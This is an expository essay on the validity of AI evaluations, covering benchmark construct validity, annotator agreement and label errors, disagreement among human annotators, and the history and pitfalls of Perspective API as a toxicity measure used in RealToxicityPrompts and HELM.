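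The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review solutions that had passed. They found many of these not good enough to accept. The review covered only 95 of the 500 tasks, but it exposes an ambiguity in the construct, because code can pass the tests without being code that a project would use.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. According to OpenAI, leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that pace, SWE-Bench Pro may not separate the best models for long either.

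A model can also score well on a benchmark and still be inconsistent. Kearns cites several studies in which small changes to questions, such as paraphrasing them or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically shifted models' scores. A high score on one wording of each question is therefore weak evidence that users can rely on the model for other wordings.

### What a score can support without a construct

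Wallach and colleagues often heard the objection that current tests are flawed but "kind of work". They reply that this is no longer good enough now that people use AI systems in so many real settings. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) answer the objection more precisely in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* by working out which conclusions need a construct and which don't.

The simplest conclusion is about more data of the same kind. If a benchmark has n examples, the measured error of a model f is

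R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the penalty for giving the answer f(xᵢ) when the gold label is yᵢ. What a user wants to know is the expected error on new examples, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. The first is a good estimate of the second if the test examples are independent of the models, if they are independent random draws from the same population as the new examples, and if there are enough of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that weaker conditions sometimes suffice.

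This argument doesn't require a definition of language understanding. A company that wants to sort its customers' emails can label a random sample of them and choose the program that makes the fewest mistakes. For this purpose, the objection is right. The company still has to decide how to label each email, but it can do so to suit its own needs.

Bolder conclusions need more evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with ImageNet and a competition to predict how young people's lives would turn out. The table applies their distinctions to the reading test.

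| Conclusion | Further evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| System A will beat system B on new questions of the same kind | None, if the three conditions hold |
| A will also beat B on other reading tests | Results from those tests, or good reason to think them similar |
| A is better at reading comprehension | A definition of reading comprehension, and evidence that the test captures it |
| No system can answer these questions | Evidence that the failures don't come from too little data or missing information |

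The rebuilt image test sets that Hardt and Recht describe belong mostly in the second row, since they support the rankings without establishing that the test measures vision in general. Once SWE-bench Verified's problems had entered the training data, its examples were no longer independent of the models, so its scores became weak evidence even for the first row. Its faulty tests are a separate problem. Even on tasks the models had never seen, the scores would have been a poor estimate of how often a model's code works, though a good estimate of how often it passes such tests.

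Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions it depends on, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. Microsoft's claim of a milestone toward general AI would then become a claim that DeBERTa had scored higher than a human comparison group on eight sets of English questions.

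## Annotation treated as measurement

Any fault in the gold labels affects every score that depends on them. The labels are themselves measurements of a concept such as toxicity, but researchers mostly judge them by whether annotators agree with one another.

### What kappa corrects for

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 comments and each flags 10 as toxic. If both flag the same 5 and pass the same 85, they agree on 90 comments. But two people who each flagged 10 comments at random would also agree on most of the 100, because most comments would be flagged by neither.

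Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. The chance that both flag a comment is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both pass it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If each annotator had flagged 50 comments and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

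Suppose two annotators are labeling comments for toxicity, and their instructions tell them to flag every comment that names a minority group. If both follow the instructions perfectly, they agree on every comment and kappa is 1. But the labels don't measure toxicity, because the annotators flag a polite remark about Muslims and don't flag a vicious insult that names no group. More annotators following the same instructions would produce the same labels, so checking agreement again wouldn't reveal the problem.

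Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that researchers often treat annotator agreement as evidence that labels are valid, when it is only evidence that they are reliable. Even as a measure of reliability, agreement is hard to interpret. They cite a count of 22 published measures of agreement, many of them mathematically equivalent, and there is no accepted threshold for a good value.

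### The choices in an annotation project

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026. Papers often leave out how a team made its decisions, so the researchers also interviewed ten people who had annotated data for research projects, nine of whom had also managed annotation.

An annotation project can be divided into four stages. A team first designs the task, which includes choosing the texts and writing the guidelines. It then selects, trains and pays annotators and collects their labels. Next it assesses the labels' quality. Finally, it either improves the labels or settles on a final version, a step called adjudication.

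Some choices that look like technicalities can change what annotators are judging. One interviewee, who had crowd workers judge the clarity of websites' terms of service, had to decide whether to strip the formatting code from the pages. The code made the text harder to read, but removing it would also remove bold type and font sizes, which can affect a page's clarity.

Another interviewee's team labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Speakers kept interrupting one another, so it was hard to decide whether an exchange contained one reference to a woman wanting sex or three. To raise agreement, the team labelled longer stretches of text and counted each exchange once. This made the labels more reliable, but they no longer captured repetition, which the team wanted to measure. The interviewee pointed out that a listener who hears a claim five times is likely to be more affected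 than one who hears it once.

Several interviewees knew that high agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels, but they aimed for it because other people would not accept their data without it. The interviews covered ten researchers, all in North America and half working on legal texts, so they can't show how common this is. They are more useful as examples of decisions that a user of the finished dataset would never see.

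### Five sources of trouble

Harvey and colleagues distinguish five possible reasons why annotators disagree or their labels look wrong. These need different remedies, though a manager may assume that somebody was careless. The table gives invented examples about a project that labels toxic comments.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error: the annotator doesn't follow the instructions | A tired annotator flags every comment with a swear word without reading the rest | Give feedback, retrain the annotator or remove their labels |
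| Ambiguity: the instructions leave the answer open | They don't say whether to flag an insult that a commenter quotes in order to condemn it | Add a rule for quotations |
| Impossibility: the data leave the answer open | The comment is "You would say that", and the comment it answers is missing | Restore the earlier comment or drop the item |
| Subjectivity: the answer depends on personal values or beliefs | Annotators differ over whether a crude joke about priests is offensive | State whose standard applies, or change the set of labels |
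| Identity: the annotator isn't the kind of person the project needs | A worker pastes in a chatbot's answers when the project wants human reactions | Remove those labels and screen annotators |

Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study of managers who treated low agreement as error, rejected large numbers of annotators' work and refused to pay for it. If the instructions were ambiguous, this would be unfair to the annotators and would not fix the problem, because the next group would have the same trouble.

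To tell the sources apart, Harvey and colleagues recommend a "cannot be labelled" option, which helps identify impossible items. They also recommend asking the same annotator to label some items again later. An annotator whose answers change may be guessing or tired, while one who repeats an unusual answer is more likely to mean it. Of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics, only 56 reported this repeat check. The check is not conclusive, because someone who has misunderstood the instructions may misunderstand them the same way twice.

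Subjectivity is the hardest source of disagreement to remedy. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions or a better set of labels, as they do for ambiguity. A rule about jokes would make the labels more consistent, but annotators could follow it and still disagree about whether the joke is offensive. The team would be replacing the annotators' opinions with its own. That is reasonable if it wants to enforce a website's rules, but unhelpful if it wants to know what readers find offensive.

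### Wrong labels in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for errors in ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have been too expensive, so they used models to find suspicious ones. For each example, a model that had not trained on it estimated the probability of every possible label. The researchers then calculated

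p(given label) − p(most likely other label)

and flagged the examples with the lowest values. They estimated the total number of errors separately to decide how many to flag. Five Mechanical Turk workers checked each flagged example, or a random sample of them for the two largest datasets. An example counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label.

On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Among the text datasets, the rate was 1.1% for internet newsgroup messages, 2.9% for IMDB film reviews and about 3.9% for Amazon product reviews. Only about half of the flagged examples were errors, so the human check was necessary.

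Some of these "errors" are not simple mistakes, though. Workers rejected the labels of 725 IMDB reviews, but a majority chose the opposite label for only 173. The rest may be mixed reviews that are neither "positive" nor "negative". In Harvey and colleagues' terms, they could be cases of ambiguity or impossibility, which more careful annotators would not fix.

Wrong labels matter most if they change which system looks best. Northcutt and colleagues tested this on 34 image models and found that correcting ImageNet's labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged. But on the images whose labels they had corrected, the order almost reversed. The large model NASNet fell from first to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes.

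Part of the reversal is unavoidable, because a model that matches the old label of such an image can't also match the new one. The corrections that the workers approved came from ResNet-50, another model in the comparison, so the results may have favoured it and models like it. The reversal is still a useful warning for datasets with many wrong labels. The researchers estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of correctable labels rose from about 3% to 9%.

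Some language datasets may well contain many wrong labels. Klie and colleagues collect published estimates that 6.1% of labels are wrong in the test set of CoNLL-2003, which tests whether systems can find names in text, and 23.9% in TACRED, which tests whether they can identify relations between people, places and organisations. For GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled with emotions, the estimate is as high as 30%. "Wrong" is harder to define there, since two readers may sincerely disagree about whether a comment expresses annoyance or disappointment.

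### Dialect, beliefs and toxicity labels

Annotators can also follow their instructions carefully and still produce labels that treat groups of writers differently. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train hate speech detectors. They used software to estimate how closely each tweet resembled African American English (AAE). In one collection of about 25,000 tweets, this estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on that collection labeled 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English associated with white speakers.

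The correlation alone doesn't prove that the annotators were biased. The tweets came from a search for words in a database of hate speech, and that search could have picked up different kinds of tweet in each dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was told to consider the writer's likely race. Workers said whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

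Annotators who saw only the text of tweets in African American English (AAE) answered "yes, this could offend someone" in 42.5% of their judgments. The share was 33.1% in the group that saw the dialect and 30.1% in the group that considered race. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from the added information. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily the correct ones. But anyone who uses the original labels is relying on judgments that could have changed if the annotators had been given this information.

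The experiment also shows why researchers report kappa. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone and 74% of the time on whether it offended them, yet the kappas were 0.48 and 0.30. Workers were much less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally, so they would have agreed on "no" more often by chance.

Annotators' beliefs matter too, but *Annotators with Attitudes* found that their links to toxicity ratings vary greatly in strength. In the first of its two studies, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. Scores on the scale of racist beliefs correlated at −0.57 with ratings of how racist the anti-Black posts were, accounting for about a third of the variation between annotators (0.57² ≈ 0.32). For the posts in African American English (AAE), the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1%. Black and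 white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

A second study in *Annotators with Attitudes* had 173 annotators rate 571 posts, some of them vulgar. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English (AAE) as more offensive and more racist. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that annotators' beliefs affect how they label anti-Black posts, and weaker evidence that beliefs affect how they label AAE posts.

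Annotators' age, gender and race leave much of their disagreement unexplained. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did little to predict who would disagree about hate speech. In another, race helped predict disagreement, as did people's use of social media and whether they considered toxic content a problem. A team that wants to explain disagreement in its data may therefore need to ask annotators about their opinions on the topic as well as their demographics.

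### Disagreement that more annotators don't remove

If disagreement were just random noise, annotators' mistakes would cancel out as more were added, and the average would settle on the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true".

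After removing unreliable workers and unusable ratings, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, as expected if everyone were estimating the same answer with some error. The other could combine several bell curves, to allow for groups who judged the pair differently. They then checked which model better predicted the ten held-out ratings, so fitting a second group that appeared only by chance would not have helped.

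For about 20% of the pairs, the ratings had a substantial second peak. In one case, raters split over whether swatting something means hitting it with force. An average rating for such a pair could fall between the two groups of raters and represent neither. Most pairs had a single consensus, so the study is not an argument against gold labels in general.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether raters disagreed because they had to imagine the missing context. They showed new examples as single words, as sentences, or with a whole paragraph of context. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Paragraphs are also more tiring to read, which could make ratings more erratic. But tiredness would not obviously split raters into camps, and the evidence for separate camps was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for words.

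A model's uncertainty is no substitute for asking many people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared the probabilities that BERT gave to each label with the spread of human answers, and the two differed far more than chance would explain. BERT sometimes gave nearly all the probability to one label when people were split, or spread it across labels when people agreed.

Experts also disagree on supposedly objective questions. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, cite a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. Unlike the sentence about swatting, a slide may have a right answer that some experts miss, so a researcher can't tell from a low kappa whether to look for the right answer or record a difference of opinion.

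### Average, distribution or individual views

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' answers, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the answers can't all be right. She distinguishes methods for resolving the variation from methods for embracing it. Researchers who embrace it can keep either the overall distribution of answers or each person's answers.

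If ten annotators judge two comments and each comment gets six votes for "toxic" and four against, a majority vote labels both "toxic". A distribution records 60% and 40% for both, which preserves the disagreement but still makes the comments look alike. With individual records, a researcher might find that the four who voted against "toxic" on the first comment were the only annotators who spoke the dialect it was written in, while the four who did so on the second had nothing obvious in common. The first comment may well be harmless slang that the other six misunderstood.

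Plank accepts that a majority vote makes sense for questions such as whether "learn" is a verb. It is also simple, and most dataset makers use it to settle disagreements. Another way to resolve variation is to delete the items on which people disagree, but Plank cites evidence that this can make models worse. It also makes a test easier by removing the hard cases.

Training on the distribution lets a model learn how divided people are. Scoring it then requires a metric that rewards this, such as cross-entropy:

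H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ,

where pₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k and qₖ is the probability the model gives it. Lower is better. If people split 60–40 on a comment, a model that predicts 60–40 scores 0.67 (with natural logarithms), and one that is 99% sure the comment is toxic scores 1.85. Accuracy would count both models as simply right. Plank found that most papers with new methods for learning from variation nevertheless tested them against a single gold label, which can't show whether the models learned it.

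People who want to keep individual annotators' views call their position perspectivism. Basile and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which researchers consult many people and combine their answers into one label, from a strong version, in which researchers keep all the labels for training and testing. *Designing NLP Systems That Adapt to Diverse Worldviews* (2024) describes a "radical" version with a separate model for each annotator.

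The main argument for perspectivism is that a majority vote always favours the larger group. If two of ten annotators belong to the group that a comment insults, the other eight can outvote them every time, even though the two may understand the comment best. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding that combined labels agree disproportionately with white annotators. They also point out that an annotator far from the average is biased only in the statistical sense, and that the average itself may be prejudiced.

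Teams that keep every view still have to decide which views should count. Some of the people who saw little racism in the anti-Black posts scored high on the scale of racist beliefs, and a moderation system that gave their opinion equal weight would let through the posts it was meant to catch. Fleisig and colleagues accept that limits are needed. A picture of a painted bird can be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are much harder to draw for toxicity, and the researchers want teams to state them openly, including whether they are consulting a whole community or only people with relevant knowledge or experience.

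It isn't clear how much these methods improve language models. Classifiers trained on the full distribution of annotators' opinions did better in Wulczyn's study of Wikipedia comments, and Basile and colleagues cite other gains. But Plank wrote in 2022 that learning directly from individual labels had shown more promise for images than for language, and that evidence was scarce. A better reason to keep individual labels is that researchers can calculate the distribution or the majority vote from them later, but can't recover them from a published gold label.

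### Cost, privacy and the need for one decision

The most obvious objection to collecting many labels per item is cost. Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 annotators per item for yes-or-no questions, so that a majority can be statistically significant. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski paid 30 cents for 20 ratings. At that low rate, 50 ratings of one pair would cost 75 cents, and labelling all 570,000 pairs in SNLI this way would cost about $430,000 before fees. A test set of 10,000 pairs is much more realistic, at $7,500. Plank suggests releasing individual labels even if only for a small part of a dataset. She also hypothesizes that richer labels might allow smaller training sets.

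Careless workers are also harder to catch if disagreement is legitimate. Even Pavlick and Kwiatkowski removed 14 people whose ratings correlated poorly with everyone else's, and such a filter could exclude someone with a consistent but unusual view. Fleisig and colleagues recommend including some items on which all reasonable people would agree, and checking whether each person's own answers are consistent.

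Privacy is a harder problem, because the information that best explains people's labels is often sensitive. A file that links each annotator's answers to their race, politics and score on a scale of racist beliefs could embarrass or endanger them if someone identified them. Removing those details protects the annotators but removes the explanation for their disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues add that asking members of minority groups to read large amounts of abuse may burden them unfairly, especially if the resulting system doesn't serve them any better.

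Many people who use annotations need a single answer. A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, and three of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed said they needed a single gold label even though they considered some of their data truly ambiguous. Giving each user a personal model avoids the problem in some cases, such as hiding comments that a particular reader dislikes, but a public forum still needs one decision about what it allows. Fleisig and colleagues also warn that a personalised system might reinforce a user's false beliefs.

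This objection applies to systems that never reach a decision, but a system can keep the labels separate and still reach one. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest passing the uncertainty on so that people who use the labels can decide how to handle it. A forum for teenagers could remove any comment that 30% of annotators find toxic, while a forum for political debate could require 80%, or give more weight to annotators from the group under discussion. Each forum would still have to defend its rule, but its users could see it and argue about it. With a majority vote, the dataset's makers choose a 50% threshold for everyone.

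## Perspective API as the standard measure of toxicity, 2017 to 2026

For much of the past decade, researchers often measured toxicity with Perspective API, Jigsaw's classifier, instead of asking annotators. They sent it a text and got back a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw had already decided whose judgments of toxicity counted and how to combine them.

### A moderation tool that researchers adopted

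*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Perspective API to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women who had been targets of Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The meeting convinced the staff that abuse makes people give up on conversations. Fortune (2017) reported the tool's launch on 23 February 2017. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, describes a trial at The New York Times, whose moderators read about 11,000 comments a day before publication. Because of this workload, the paper opened only about 10% of its articles to comments. Toxicity scores let the moderators sort the comments and get through them faster.

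According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw advised customers not to moderate without human review, because a model will always make some mistakes, and not to use Perspective's scores to judge a person's character.

Researchers had good practical reasons to use Perspective. It was free and scored a text in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw could raise the request limit for people who asked. It accepted raw sentences, returned a single number and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw also documented it better than companies usually do, with academic papers, advice on thresholds, and model cards, which are short descriptions of a model's purpose and performance. About 4,500 teams entered Jigsaw's first public competition for toxicity classifiers.

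Perspective grew out of work with Wikimedia, and The New York Times gave Jigsaw 16 million moderated comments. In 2021, Jigsaw announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that Perspective API's popularity became a reason to use it. Researchers who scored texts with it could compare their results with those of earlier papers, which they could not do with a better but unknown classifier.

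Jigsaw will close Perspective API after 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that advances in AI have reduced demand for a separate tool of this kind and that it wants to work on other problems. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

### What 241 papers used it for

To find out how much research depended on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases of academic papers and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they obtained the full text of 397 papers, and 229 of these used or studied the tool. They found 12 more by tracing where datasets had come from. They gave each paper one label.

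| Use | Papers | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83 | Compared Perspective with other classifiers on labelled data |
| Evaluating language models | 61 | Scored what models wrote, or the prompts meant to provoke them |
| Social science | 50 | Measured toxicity in online discussions |
| Filtering training data | 29 | Removed texts that Perspective flagged |
| Critique | 18 | Examined Perspective itself |

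Researchers relied on Perspective's scores as measurements in 140 of the papers. The categories are a little uncertain, since one researcher assigned the labels and a language model used as a check gave the same label 80.3% of the time. The total is probably too low, because the search missed the 12 papers that turned up later.

Hartmann and colleagues don't think the 83 comparisons validate Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. If a dataset's labels mark hate speech, a good result shows that Perspective is good at finding hate speech. If they mark toxicity, they usually come from Jigsaw's own annotation scheme, so a good result shows only that the classifier learned the scheme. Their argument is slightly too strict, because agreement with independent labels for a related concept is some evidence of validity, though not enough to justify using the tool for everything in the table.

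### RealToxicityPrompts

One benchmark did a great deal to make Perspective the standard for language models. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, wanted to measure how easily a model slips into abuse. They used Perspective at almost every stage:

1. They scored sentences from a large collection of English web pages and took 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all.
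2. They cut each sentence in half and scored the halves separately. A first half that scored above 0.5 became a "toxic prompt", and there were about 22,000 of these.
3. They had a language model continue each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time.
4. They scored the continuations. One metric, expected maximum toxicity, averages the highest score for each prompt. Another is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation.

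GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the non-toxic prompts. This sounds worse than it is because each prompt was given 25 continuations. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, a 2.7% chance would be enough to produce that result.

Gehman and colleagues also compared Perspective with their own judgment. They agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, and the correlation with its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. So the tool was less accurate on machine-written text, which the benchmark uses it to grade. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, said in a Fast Company article excerpted on Slashdot that Jigsaw's goal was "humans talking to humans" and that it had to be a little careful about using Perspective on AI.

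Developers adopted the procedure anyway. Google used it for the language model described in *GLaM* (2021), and Stanford researchers included it in HELM, a large collection of tests for comparing language models. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to assess their models' output and remove harmful text from training data. Branford and Kraft cite RealToxicityPrompts as an example of a benchmark whose scores people came to accept as ground truth.

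### A definition based on leaving

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment partly by its effect, as one likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues object that toxic content often has the opposite effect. They cite an experiment in which removing such content from social media feeds reduced the time users spent on them, and a study of Twitter in which toxic conversations drew more replies than others.

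These findings don't refute the definition, because Jigsaw was worried about people leaving, and a comment can drive out the person it insults while entertaining fifty other readers. But they show that a comment's effect depends on the reader, which a single score can't express. In a survey of 17,280 people, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Jigsaw's labels also recorded annotators' guesses about whether a comment would make someone leave, not whether anyone actually left.

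The annotators also worked from a looser definition than the published one. A comment qualified if it was either rude or likely to drive someone away. Rieder and Skop quote the wording the annotators saw: "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Jigsaw didn't use the "or" consistently. Annotators of its competition data had a version without it, according to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, while Google's launch announcement included an "or".

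Perspective also scored each text without the conversation around it. The annotators had seen the comments without it too, so the classifier learned the judgments they made. But participants in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they had contextual information.

Context can also make a text harmless, as when someone quotes a slur to condemn it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes a test in which Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of comments that denounced hate speech while quoting or referring to it.

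Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation didn't mention. A long, polite comment that ended with a threat could therefore get a low score.

### What a score of 0.9 means

Gehman and colleagues read the score as the probability that a text is toxic, and Vasserman confirmed that reading in VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*. Hartmann and colleagues reply that the score doesn't correspond to any real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised it on a sample in which half of the texts were toxic. Both may be right. Perhaps 90% of the texts that scored 0.9 in that sample were toxic, but where toxic texts are rare, a smaller share of the texts with that score would be.

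Suppose a detector catches 90% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens with 10,000 comments.

| | Half are toxic | 1% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5,000 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 4,500 | 90 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the second there are so many harmless comments that the 10% it gets wrong far outnumber the toxic comments it catches. In general, if π is the share of comments that are toxic, d the share of toxic comments the detector catches and f the share of harmless comments it flags, then

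share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

A share of 1% is realistic. Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in 0.9% of randomly chosen Wikipedia comments.

The same reasoning applies to individual scores. If a score s is a correct probability in a half-toxic sample, the odds that a text with that score is toxic somewhere else are

s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π).

In the half-toxic sample, a comment that scores 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 of being toxic. Where 1% of comments are toxic, the odds fall to 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of 8%. For a score of 0.5, the threshold in RealToxicityPrompts, the probability is 1%. These figures assume that toxic comments get similar scores in both settings, and that harmless ones do too. According to VentureBeat, clients such as The New York Times set their thresholds at 0.7 to 0.9. Higher thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more toxic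 comments.

A moderator who reads every flagged comment loses some time to false alarms, but they do more damage to research. A social scientist who simply counted the flags from the detector in the table would report that 10.8% of comments were toxic when the true figure was 1%.

False alarms can also change which language model looks safer. A model whose replies are toxic 1% of the time would have 10.8% of them flagged, and a model at 2% would have 11.6%. But if the first model writes more about religion, and the detector wrongly flags 11% of its harmless replies instead of 10%, its total rises to 11.8% and it looks worse than a model that is toxic twice as often. *GLaM* says that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications. At such low rates, differences in false alarms can easily hide differences in actual toxicity.

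A researcher who knows both error rates can correct for them, because the true share is (flagged share − f) / (d − f). Here that gives (0.108 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 1%. But the researcher must first measure the error rates by having people label a sample of the same kind of text. Perspective had attracted many users because it seemed to make such labeling unnecessary.

### The same texts, scored again

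Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, and users could not choose an older version. Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce all of them. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the tool.

Pozzobon and colleagues first used Perspective API to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. By February 2023, about 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. The dataset was built to have 25,000 sentences in the top quarter of the toxicity scale, but after rescoring that range had about 5,200.

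Many of the new scores were clearly better. The old version had given 0.87 to the beginning of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, presumably because of its name, and 0.84 to the beginning of one about arthropods being invertebrates. The new version gave them 0.01 and 0.11. It also caught swearwords inside longer words, which the old one had missed. Jigsaw's improvements would have helped moderators, but they caused a problem for researchers, who were unknowingly comparing scores from different versions.

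In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts of the 37 language models in its toxicity ranking. The share of outputs scored as toxic, HELM's main toxicity metric, changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. With the least toxic model ranked first, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

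These moves look dramatic partly because many of the models had such similar scores that a small change could shift a model several places. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone looking for a safe model would have had much the same shortlist. But a researcher who cited the lower half of the ranking as evidence that one company's models were more toxic than another's could have been wrong.

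Research on reducing toxicity had a similar problem. The paper introducing one method, UDDIA, took the scores for competing methods from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months after UDDIA's publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. The other methods' scores also changed, by different amounts. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA was more toxic than its paper had reported, and DAPT, an older method, was less toxic.

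Many teams scored new continuations but kept the labels that Gehman's team had given the prompts in 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues consider this incorrect because it mixes scores from two versions of the tool. It also made models look safer. When Pozzobon's team rescored the prompts too, measured toxicity rose, especially for toxic prompts, probably because many prompts in the old "toxic" group, like the one about the football club, don't lead models to write abuse.

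Even two RealToxicityPrompts results may not be comparable. HELM generates five continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gives a model fewer chances to produce toxic output, and it uses Perspective's score for a section of the text instead of the whole.

Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to publish the texts their models produce, record the date of scoring, and rescore all the texts before comparing results. They also wanted benchmarks such as HELM to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever a new model was added, and to rescore all the older models if the fixed set's scores had changed. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible from January 2027.

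### Incivility, identity and language

Some researchers used the toxicity score to measure something else. Hartmann and colleagues cite Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with people's judgments of political incivility. They tried every threshold, and the best F1 score was 0.33. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If precision and recall are both one-third, F1 is 0.33. Two-thirds of the flagged tweets would then be civil, and the tool would miss two-thirds of the uncivil ones.

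F1 also falls when what is being detected is rare. The invented detector in the table would score only 0.15 if 1% of comments were toxic. We therefore can't tell from the 0.33 how much of the failure comes from the difference between toxicity and incivility. Whatever the cause, these labels are too unreliable for deciding whether a particular tweet is uncivil.

Hartmann and colleagues say that a 2023 study by Frimer and colleagues, which found rising incivility among American politicians on Twitter, used the toxicity score without acknowledging the mismatch. The finding could still be right, because even a poor detector can pick up a trend if its errors stay constant over time. But those errors may change if politicians start to discuss different subjects or use different insults.

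Perspective also treated groups differently, and users noticed within months of the launch. In September, Fortune (2017) reported that the sentence "I am a gay black woman" got a toxicity score of 87%. Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a data engineering conference, contain similar examples from a naively trained model, which gave toxicity scores of 0.82 to an announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival and 0.46 to a plain definition of a Muslim. As with the word "homosexual" in the tests by Borkan and colleagues, the model was reacting to words that often appear in abuse.

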